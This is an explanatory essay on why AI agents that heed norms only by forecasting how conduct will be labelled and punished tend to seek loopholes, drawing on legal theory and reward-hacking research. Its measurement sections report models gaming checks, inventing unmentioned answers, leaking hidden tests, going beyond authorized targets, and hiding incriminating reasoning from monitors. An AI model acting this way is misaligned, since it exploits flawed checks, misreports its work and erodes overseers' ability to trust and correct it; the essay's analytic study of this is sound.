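# How AI agents that only predict how their conduct will be classified come to seek loopholes

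## Norms reduced to a predicted label

A label-predicting agent is a person, firm or machine that pursues its own goal and takes account of norms only by predicting how the community would judge an action and what penalty would follow. The idea now matters in practice because companies are releasing AI agents, programs that take a general instruction from a user, make a plan and carry it out with little supervision. An agent that runs a small business or picks suppliers for a retailer will keep encountering laws, trade customs and house rules that nobody listed for it beforehand. Some researchers therefore propose giving such agents the ability to work out, as they go, what the people around them accept and what they punish. But an agent that attends to norms only because violations are penalized has reason to look for loopholes, meaning conduct that defeats the purpose of a norm without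 drawing an adverse judgment or penalty.

The "bad man" in *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., is a human version of this agent. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as this man would. The bad man doesn't care about the morality of a rule, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. To him, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes used the figure to separate law from morals, not to recommend the man's character.

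### Why the theory starts from classification

Holmes's bad man watches courts, but most conduct never reaches one. *What is Law?* (2012), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, models groups that have no courts or police. In the model, collective punishment by ordinary members is enough to deter wrongdoing, even though all members are self-interested. Members whom the wrongdoer did not harm punish him through mockery, criticism, refusal to do business or expulsion from the group.

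Punishment by a group works only if the punishers agree on what to punish. If half a village shuns a man for selling on a holy day and the other half shuns those who refuse to buy from him, nobody can learn anything from being shunned. The group needs a single shared labelling of conduct as punishable or not, and Hadfield and Weingast call whatever provides it a classification institution. It can be a court, a regulator, a council of elders or the moderators of an online platform. It can also be settled custom, in which case nobody announces the labels and an outsider can learn them only by watching what people avoid and what gets them into trouble.

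In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) begin with labels rather than rules because a rule already implies both that somebody has classified an act as wrong and that people expect consequences for it. A theory of where rules come from cannot assume both at the start. Separating them also allows for prohibitions that everyone knows and nobody enforces. The model puts punishment before obedience for a similar reason. Once members reliably punish whatever the institution labels punishable, self-interest leads them to obey.

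Two features of this account matter for label-predicting agents. First, the model depends on its members being predictors. Hadfield and Weingast derive a list of qualities that an institution must have if people are to coordinate on it, including stability, clarity, generality and neutrality. Stability matters largely because it lets members foresee which acts they should avoid and which they should punish. Members are supposed to forecast the label, so the ordinary member is already something like the bad man. Second, the model assumes nothing specifically human about its agents, only that they pursue their goals rationally, which is why Hadfield and her co-authors think it can accommodate machines.

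### Normative competence

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, used an old example from the field to illustrate what machines lack. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker paid the same way walks around it. According to Hadfield, the worker imagines that if he broke the vase, his employer might withhold wages or fire him, and his neighbours might think him an idiot. His contract doesn't mention vases, so he relies on his forecast of other people's reactions.

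Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call this ability normative competence, and they give it a formal definition. The environment contains a classification scheme, which assigns each action in each situation a label of permissible or impermissible, and a sanctioning scheme, which gives the probabilities of the various responses that others may make to a violation. The agent knows neither. It holds beliefs about which combination of schemes it has landed in and revises them as feedback comes in; the technical name for a problem of this form is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its reward combines the material payoff of what it does with the sanctions it can expect. For a single choice, a simplified version of the sum is:

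value of an action = material payoff − (probability of a sanction × cost of the sanction)

This learning agent can be compared with an informed one that knows the true classifications and sanctions from the outset. The learner is "ε normatively competent" if its expected reward, across the communities it might find itself in, is within ε of the informed agent's. A small ε means that starting without knowledge of the norms reduces the learner's reward only slightly. Often ε cannot be zero, because when the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, every newcomer must do so at least once.

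Suppose an agent that buys stock for a shop can gain $1,000 by paying a small supplier two months late. Local traders regard this as punishable, and their reaction would cost the shop $5,000. The informed agent pays on time and gains nothing. A learner that puts the chance of a reaction at one in ten expects to gain $500, so it pays late and loses $4,000. Under the definition, that shortfall counts against its competence. But if the traders would condemn the late payment but never hear of it, the informed agent also pays late, and a learner that does the same counts as perfectly competent.

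So ε measures the loss from mistaken forecasts, not the number of violations. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell recognize that a highly competent agent could still depart from community norms in ways that are hard to detect. They pair competence with a separate property, normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished. An agent that has competence without normative compliance is a label-predicting agent.

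### Where the forecast comes from

The text of the rules is the obvious source for predicting how conduct will be classified, but it rarely settles the classification, because what a community enforces can drift from what it has announced and even a plain rule takes judgement to apply. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a numerical speed limit, where the verdict on a driver may depend on whether visibility was poor or children were nearby.

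Past decisions help a forecaster predict how an institution will classify conduct, if the forecaster knows how the institution reasons from one case to the next. In her talk, Hadfield defined normative reasoning as reasoning to predict how conduct will be classified. She said that law students spend much of their training learning the conventions of this reasoning, such as that an argument should be consistent with earlier judgments or explain why it departs from them, and that it should cite sources the court accepts. Someone who knows those conventions can treat as less likely any outcome that the judges would struggle to justify.

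Where norms are unwritten, the agent has to learn them by watching who gets punished. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need (on nine foraging trips they took 402 and used 9). A machine that learned only the steps that improve the arrow would drop much of this as pointless. The better evidence that the practice is a norm is how the others treat the one man who makes his arrows differently, overlong and with bright feathers. They mock him, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village.

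Observation also informs the second half of the forecast, the chance that anybody will act on the label. In the same paper, the researchers simulated groups whose members know all the rules but not how many of their fellows enforce them. Each member counts the bystanders it has seen punish (α) and not punish (β), with a few imaginary observations added at the start to represent prior belief, and estimates the probability that the next one will punish as α/(α + β). Rules of no practical consequence, such as dress codes, which the researchers call "silly rules", give members extra chances to see who enforces, at little risk to anyone. If enforcement is no burden to the enforcer, uncertainty about the share of punishers does almost no harm once silly rules make up nearly all of the rulebook.

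Evaluations of language models have mostly tested whether a model can predict how conduct will be labeled, which is a different skill from predicting how others will respond to it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that a model also has to anticipate who will enforce a norm and how, since enforcement can range from public shame to prison.

Finally, an agent can ask an outside source how conduct is classified. Online platforms already do this with child sexual abuse material by checking uploads against a registry that holds a digital fingerprint of each known file. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want something far broader, which they call Model Specification Institutions. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down the standards, publish examples of conduct that meets them, and run an online service to answer agents' questions. A hard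 question could go to a human jury. It could also go to a system that predicts what such a jury would decide, which would be faster but would give the agent a predicted label. The operators would regularly check the system's predictions against real jury decisions.

### An early forecaster

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, placed an agent running on GPT-4, then a leading language model, in an imaginary farming village with five crops. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which crop everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts and criticized anyone who picked the wrong crop. The agent had to find out which chieftain, if any, the village listened to.

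The normative module was an extra component that prompted the language model to predict, for each action under consideration, whether the community would criticize it and whether a given chieftain would. The module then weighted each chieftain by how well the two predictions matched, using a standard learning method that reduces the influence of sources that are repeatedly wrong. Over a few rounds, the agent came to rely on the chieftain whose judgments best predicted the community's criticism.

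When the village ignored its only chieftain, an agent with the module still followed him if it had just one other villager to learn from, but almost stopped when it had five. An agent without the module kept obeying a chieftain nobody else obeyed. With several chieftains and one real authority, the agent with the module made the conforming choice at least 90% of the time in every condition, while the other agent often failed to settle on it. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and the villagers' complaints stated the norm, which made the task easy. The experiment contributed a design in which an agent chooses its actions by predicting whether anyone will object.

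### How well models forecast now

Language models already predict how Americans judge everyday manners better than most people do. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. A panel of 555 Americans had rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), with about 40 ratings per scenario. The models had to predict each scenario's average rating. GPT-4.5 missed it by 0.68 points on average and captured 89% of the variation between scenarios. None of the 555 participants gave ratings closer to the group's average. Three other 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, missed by 0.76 to 0.87 points on average and came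 closer than at least 98% of the participants.

That comparison was slightly unfair, because the people gave their own opinions while the models predicted the mean. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) fixed this in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. They asked 320 people to estimate the mean too, and six models still clearly beat the typical human.

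Both studies found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The American panel gave kissing at the movies an average rating of 4.57, about the middle of the scale, but the four models in the 2025 study estimated it at between 6.11 and 7.53. An agent relying on any of them would expect approval where the public is lukewarm, and consulting a second model would not have corrected the error. People make larger but different errors, so in the 2026 study averages that mixed human and machine estimates were more accurate than averages of either kind alone.

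Models are less accurate at predicting how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models, the newest from early 2026, on 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Prompts in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models recovered the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. The survey used convenience samples, mostly students, so its figures are rough, but one model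 did hardly any better when asked specifically about students.

All of these studies measure opinions about manners. An average rating differs from a moderator's decision or a court's judgment, and it carries no penalty. The scenarios are also familiar, so models can learn about them from text before being tested.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) invented 48 norms so that no model could have learned them in training. One norm required a star symbol in every message, and another required the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". A newcomer, played by a small language model, joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message obeyed the hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions, it mostly failed to learn the norm, even when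 the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet.

Adding a normative module, here a component that studied transcripts and edited the newcomer's messages, made the messages follow the norm much more often. The average rate varied with the model inside the module, at 68.5% with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. It also varied with the kind of norm. Messages succeeded in 60.8% of cases when the norm was to insert a symbol or a fixed phrase, but in only 17.2% when it was to use a word an exact number of times.

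Those rates understate how well the models forecast, because a model may know that "true" has to appear exactly twice and still miscount. A second experiment tests the forecast more directly. The researchers gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more quirks it copied. Some modules produced written guesses that also confused quirks with the norm. One correctly named a lightning-bolt symbol as required, then added a star and two words that were only other speakers' habits. Children copy less of this kind of behavior when copying becomes burdensome. When the researchers capped messages at 200 words and introduced long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, the models kept copying, and both their accuracy and their norm-following fell steeply.

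Wynn and colleagues conclude that current systems imitate behaviour well but do not discern which behaviour a community enforces. That may be too broad a conclusion for the strongest models of late 2026, because much of the evidence comes from small ones. A model that mistakes every local habit for a rule is overly cautious, and it is bad at finding loopholes because it cannot tell where enforcement stops. Predicting enforcement better would correct the excess caution, but it would also let an agent with no other attachment to the norms see which violations carry no penalty.

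An agent that only predicts how its conduct will be classified can profit from three kinds of loophole. The first is misclassification, where the institution sees the conduct and clears it even though it violates the norm. The second is a detection gap, where the institution would condemn the conduct but is unlikely to see it. The third is unaddressed conduct, which the institution has not yet decided how to label, so the agent does not yet face an adverse verdict.

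## How optimizing against the forecast selects its errors

A label-predicting agent can use its forecast as a filter or as a price. An agent that filters discards every plan it expects the institution to condemn and takes the most profitable of the rest:

choose the highest payoff among the plans that the institution will probably clear

Because forecasts are rarely certain, the filter needs a cut-off, such as discarding any plan with more than a 1% chance of an adverse label. An agent that weighs penalties against payoffs discards no plans. It subtracts each plan's expected penalty from its payoff, using the calculation given earlier, and takes the plan with the highest result.

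These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a plan would earn a shop $10,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected fine is $2,500, so the pricing agent goes ahead, while a filtering agent with a 1% cut-off drops the plan. The pricing agent will also commit violations that it is sure the authorities will punish, if the fine is smaller than the profit. Holmes's bad man would break a contract on this reasoning, but he wouldn't be using a loophole, because the court labels the breach correctly and makes him pay.

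When penalties are heavy, the two rules work similarly. If the fine in the example were $1 million, the pricing agent would try the plan only if the chance of a fine were below 1%, which is also the filtering agent's cut-off. Both agents then choose among plans that look safe, so the argument below mostly uses the simpler filter.

### The agent's errors and the institution's errors

The agent makes a forecasting error when it predicts a label that the institution would not give. The institution makes an error when it gives a label that is wrong by the norm's standard. These errors can occur separately, and they have opposite effects on the agent.

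Forecasting errors cost the agent money. It pays a penalty for a plan it thought was safe, or passes up a lawful plan because it wrongly expected a penalty. When it is penalized, it can also learn where its forecast was wrong and improve the next one. But when the institution mistakenly clears a wrongful plan, the agent keeps the profit and pays no penalty, so its experience gives it no reason to stop.

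Better forecasting therefore removes only the agent's errors, not the institution's. A perfect forecaster knows which plans the institution will clear, including the wrongful ones it will clear by mistake, and neither decision rule gives the agent a reason to avoid those.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans. Of these, 100 are wrongful, and each of the 100 serves the agent's goal better than any lawful plan. The institution flags 95 of the wrongful plans and clears the other 5, along with all 900 lawful plans. The agent forecasts every label correctly.

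The institution labels 995 of the 1,000 plans correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%, which is excellent by ordinary measures. Only 5 of the 905 plans it clears are wrongful, so a person who picked a cleared plan at random would do something wrongful about once in 181 tries. But the agent ranks the cleared plans by payoff, and the 5 wrongful ones have the highest payoffs, so it picks a wrongful plan every time.

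The accuracy figure weights every plan equally, but the agent carries out only one. A regulator could test its labels on a random sample of plans and truthfully report 99.5% accuracy, even if everything the agent did was wrongful.

A less accurate agent behaves no better, but it gets punished more. Suppose the institution would clear 5 of every 100 wrongful plans and flag the other 95. An agent that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time for each group will recognize about 4.75 of the 5 as safe, but it will also mistake about 4.75 of the 95 for safe ones. About half of the wrongful plans that look safe to it would therefore bring a penalty. At 99% accuracy the figures are 4.95 and 0.95, and the share that would bring a penalty falls to 16%. At 100% it is zero. At all three accuracy levels, the agent almost always chooses a wrongful plan.

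The exact number of escapes matters little, because the agent needs only one. Suppose each of n wrongful plans has the same chance q of escaping the institution's notice or judgment, independently of the others. The institution stops all of them with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one escapes is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Number of wrongful plans (n) | q = 5% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
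| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An institution that misses one wrongful plan in 1,000 will probably catch them all if an agent has 100 such plans to choose from. If the agent has 10,000, the institution will almost certainly miss at least one. To keep the chance of a miss at 5%, it could miss only about one plan in 1,950 when there are 100 plans, and one in 195,000 when there are 10,000. The error rate has to fall about as fast as the number of plans grows. This is hard for an institution staffed by people, because software can often produce another thousand variations on a plan with little computation.

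### What weakens the result

The table assumes that errors are independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster. If all 100 wrongful plans are variations on one trick, which the institution either understands or doesn't, the chance of an escape at q = 5% is 5%, not 99.4%. If the plans fall into ten families of ten, and the plans in each family are either all caught or all missed, the chance is 40.1%. Clustering makes escapes less likely, but when one plan gets through, so does its whole family, and an agent that finds one member can easily find the others.

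The agent also has to find a wrongful plan that the institution clears. In the worked example, 5 of the 1,000 plans fit this description. An agent that looked at 10 plans chosen at random would have a 4.9% chance of finding at least one of them. With 100 plans the chance is 41%, and with 500 it is 97%.

In *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, Grok-4 Fast Reasoning did not game any of its 400 tasks because it searched too little to cheat. When a task was difficult, it moved on after four or five turns, whereas other models kept going and began to cheat. None of its 1,576 commands touched the files containing the tests, so it never learned what it could exploit. This is weak reassurance about the model's character, since a more persistent version might have found the same opportunities to cheat as the other models.

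Wrongful plans may also pay no better than lawful ones. If payoff were unrelated to wrongfulness, the most profitable cleared plan would be wrongful only once in 181 times, as often as a randomly chosen one. The example assumes that every wrongful plan pays more than every lawful one, but the result requires only one cleared wrongful plan that pays more than the best lawful plan. Such plans are likely wherever a norm forbids something profitable, such as deceiving customers or dumping waste. They are unlikely under the "silly rules" in the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because breaking a rule such as a dress code rarely earns money.

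Uncertainty can also keep a pricing agent from breaking the law. Suppose a wrongful plan pays $1,000 more than the best lawful plan and the penalty is $50,000. The agent should try the wrongful plan only if it puts the chance of a penalty below 2%. If it knows only that the institution catches 95% of wrongful plans, it will stay lawful. To expect a profit from a wrongful plan, it must be more than 98% confident that the plan is among the 5% that escape. This caution fades as the agent's forecasts improve, though a larger penalty makes it last longer. With a $500,000 penalty, the agent would need to put the risk below 0.2%.

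### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a similar problem, called specification gaming or reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not want. In one well-known example, a boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists this example beside a human one, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

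The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. People adopt a measure as a proxy for a goal because conduct that scores highly ordinarily serves the goal. But someone who searches for high-scoring conduct may also find conduct that scores highly without serving the goal. A wider search finds more of these cases, so the highest-scoring conduct is more likely to be one of them.

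This may not show in early results. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which optimizing a proxy at first raised both the proxy and the true reward. Then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The worked example follows a similar pattern as the search widens. An agent that considers 10 plans nearly always chooses a lawful one, while an agent that considers 500 nearly always chooses a wrongful one. The agent's expected profit rises throughout.

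Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It uses two reward functions, one for what the designer really wants and one for the proxy. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for how the agent behaves, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected totals that it earns under the two functions. The functions are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

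The proxy and true functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns one point for the attic, one for the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. If it earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

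The label example also fits the definition. Suppose the true reward is a plan's payoff minus a large deduction if the plan is wrongful, and the proxy is the payoff minus the same deduction if the institution flags the plan. These functions differ on only 5 of the 1,000 plans, but one of those 5 scores higher than the best lawful plan under the proxy and lower under the true reward. One such reversal is enough to make the pair hackable.

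Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is almost impossible to avoid when the agent may adopt any policy, including policies that choose actions partly by chance. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equally, which are useless. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if two such sums weight the actions even slightly differently, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With a finite list of policies, there are always useful but imperfect proxies that cannot be hacked. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting what the agent can do or how hard it optimizes, unless designers give up optimizing a reward altogether.

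The definition is strict. It counts any reversal, even one involving behaviour no agent would find, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to ordinary use. It starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy.

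This version also fits the worked example, where the reference is a person who picks at random from all 1,000 plans. Among that person's choices, the institution's flags have a correlation of 0.97 with wrongdoing, and 10% of the plans are wrongful. All of the label-predicting agent's choices are wrongful. If a wrongful plan does much more harm than its extra profit is worth, the agent does worse than the person picking at random.

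### How a label differs from a reward

Specification gaming and loophole-seeking both come from selecting hard against an imperfect proxy, but the proxy is usually the objective in the first and a constraint in the second. The boat in the racing game collects points because points are its whole objective. A label-predicting agent pursues something else, such as profit, and the label only limits how it may do so. Once a plan is safe, the agent gains nothing by making it safer. If the most profitable plan is lawful, the institution's mistakes do no harm. The agent has reason to look for a faulty label only where a correct one would block a better payoff.

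A pricing agent is closer to the machine-learning case, since the total it maximizes includes the expected penalty. Training can also turn a rule into a limit on the search. In the experiments in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a plan is rewarded for its results but gets zero reward if it breaks a current rule.

An institution can also respond to what the agent does. A court can extend a rule to a new case, and a platform can reverse a decision after complaints, whereas a reward function stays fixed until a developer changes it. A forward-looking agent has to predict the institution's responses too, and a loophole that will probably close next month is worth less to it than one that will last for years. Institutions and reward functions differ here only in degree, because developers also repair tests when they notice models exploiting them.

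For these reasons, the rate at which a model games coding tests does not show how often it would exploit tax law or a neighbour's trust. Such measurements do test a narrower claim on which the argument depends, that capable models with a goal and a flawed check will often choose conduct that passes the check and defeats its purpose.

### Measurements in current models

The task closest to that description is in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). Each model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid sales fell short of the quota. The emails it was given offered ways to make up the difference, such as logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount, and the recording tool added up whatever the model entered. The researchers counted the model as gaming the task if it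 reached the quota.

This was one of eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In another, the model had to answer a set of questions stored in files, one of which was empty. According to the prompt, a program would check only whether every question had an answer in the right format. Some models invented an answer and didn't mention the empty file.

Every frontier model in the study gamed some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The models are mostly from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that gaming rose after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for correct results. The researchers compared four openly available models with the versions made from them by this training, and the rate of gaming was higher in all four trained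 versions, by between 32% and 170%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a separate comparison with a similar result. On a test of reward hacking with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task 0.6% of the time and its reinforcement-trained relative R1-Zero 13.9% of the time.

It is less clear that the models were working out what the checker would accept. If they were, more reasoning should have produced steadily more gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low effort in all six models, but in three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as often without reasoning as with it. Part of the behaviour may therefore be a habit from training rather than the result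 of reasoning about the checker.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, favours the habit explanation. On hard programming tasks, nearly every model tested, though not Claude Opus 4.8, searched the project's history or the rest of the machine for an existing solution, even though Gui had removed anything useful. Gui argues that these models had learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers. Such a habit can persist where it brings no benefit, which the decision rules above would not predict. It could also lead a model to exploit a flawed check without any skill at forecasting labels.

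METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

METR normally reports a "50% time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is based on how long the task takes people. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and at over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of ability and notes that the wording of prompts and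 instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, a grader that accepted every passing submission would have overestimated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold.

A flawed check can also select bad work without any intent to cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The written specification required the combinations, so a sound program would pass both sets.

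The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran on, but did worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size predicted the gap only roughly. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs. Letting agents revise their work for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse.

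Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that much of what the benchmark calls reward hacking is poor engineering. A weak model may build features that fail to work together because it can't do better. This matters less to the selection argument than it seems to, because a process that keeps whichever version passes the largest number of visible tests will keep a lookup table whether or not its author meant to deceive anyone.

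More capable models do not cheat less in every setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with a defined target and explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried at least sometimes to go beyond the target or break a rule, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger models. AISI infers that the details of training matter more than ability alone. When a configuration mistake made one exercise impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead.

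These studies define cheating differently and give models different opportunities to cheat, so averaging their rates would be meaningless. Together they show that the behaviour is widespread but varies a great deal between models. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A developer can evidently train much of this behaviour away, at least in the situations it tests.

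OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes Astra harder to monitor. When METR evaluated Sol, it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection.

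## Conduct the institution would misclassify

The earlier example of an institution that mistakenly clears 5 of 100 wrongful plans assumes that a label can be wrong. This assumption is hard to make sense of if a norm is only whatever the community labels punishable and then punishes. Wynn and colleagues treat norms roughly this way, and they note that enforcement can stabilize almost any arbitrary rule. When the agents in their experiment demand a star in every message, no further fact about stars could show that the demand is mistaken. Likewise, an agent that only predicts labels has no basis in its view of norms for concluding that an institution misjudged the conduct.

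### Final rulings can still be wrong

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) answered the claim that the law is simply what the courts say it is. He compared courts to the scorer in a game. People can play cricket without a scorer because the players can apply the scoring rule themselves and will mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, their own counts no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

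Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game, a player's statement about the score could only be a forecast of the scorer's ruling, and the scorer could never make a mistake. In ordinary games and legal systems, the rules have a core of settled meaning that officials are not free to ignore.

An agent that only predicts labels treats every institution as if it were playing "scorer's discretion", Hart's imagined game in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. Hart argues that predictions about courts mostly work because judges accept rules as standards, just as we can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because the player accepts that rule. The agent can still forecast well, but its forecasts depend on judges accepting rules in a way that it does not.

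Some legal theorists doubt that a final ruling can be legally wrong. In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan objects that Hart's view sometimes makes it legally correct to do what is not legally correct. Later, in *Another way to meet Hart's challenge* (2018), Kristan proposes that final decisions are not legally fallible at all, and that their critics are instead challenging the presupposition that the decisions agree with the authoritative legal sources. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) keeps Hart's distinction between finality and infallibility by separating two things a judge does in finding a defendant guilty. The judge settles the dispute, which makes the defendant guilty for legal purposes until another court overturns the verdict. The judge also asserts that the verdict is right in law, and others can contest that assertion.

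Loopholes can exist whichever account in this debate is right. Under each, people can criticize a ruling by some standard outside it, but the ruling takes effect in the meantime, which is enough for an agent that wants only to avoid a penalty.

An institution can also make the same mistake every time, which is a harder problem. Hart accepts that a game survives occasional bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players go along with them, the game has turned into scorer's discretion. An agent can only plan to exploit mistakes it can foresee, but the more regularly an institution makes a mistake, the more the mistake looks like the rule. Suppose a platform bans adverts for fake cures, but its moderators pass every such advert that carries the words "not medical advice". One observer could say that the moderators misapply the ban, and another that the real rule bans only adverts without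 the disclaimer. The moderators' past decisions fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires a benchmark from outside that record.

### Benchmarks for a wrong label

Suppose a city requires sprinklers in any building with more than ten flats, and two landlords each own a building with twelve. One hides two flats behind a false wall. The other registers each of his building's two staircases as a separate building of six flats and tells the inspector what he has done. The inspector approves both landlords' buildings without sprinklers.

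Both clearances are wrong given the rule's purpose, since the same number of people face the same risk of fire. But only the clearance of the hidden flats differs from what the inspector would have decided with full information, because the inspector already knew everything about the other building. If the tenants appealed, a tribunal would probably reverse the clearance of the hidden flats once it learned of the wall. It might uphold the other clearance on the ground that each registered building has only six flats.

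A rule's purpose matches the idea of a loophole most closely, but people can disagree about what that purpose is and how much weight it should have. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits a 1958 dispute over an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller replied that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

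A rule's purpose can be uncertain too. In Hart's chapter, the lawmakers have decided to protect peace in the park even though this means excluding cars and buses. They have never considered a child's electric toy car, so they have not decided how much peace to give up for children's play. Until somebody decides that, the rule's purpose cannot settle whether the toy car is excluded. Some rules, such as the demand for a star in every message, may have no purpose beyond the practice of enforcing them. In that case, only the rule's settled meaning can show that a label is wrong.

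The verdict after appeal has the advantage of being observable, but somebody has to bring the appeal, and the person who benefited from a wrongful clearance won't. Appeals must also end with a final tribunal, whose members are as fallible as anyone else. An agent that predicts labels will treat the appeal verdict as another label to predict.

The full-information benchmark works well for deception, but it fails when an institution knows all the facts and still misreads its own rule, or reads it so literally that the rule stops working.

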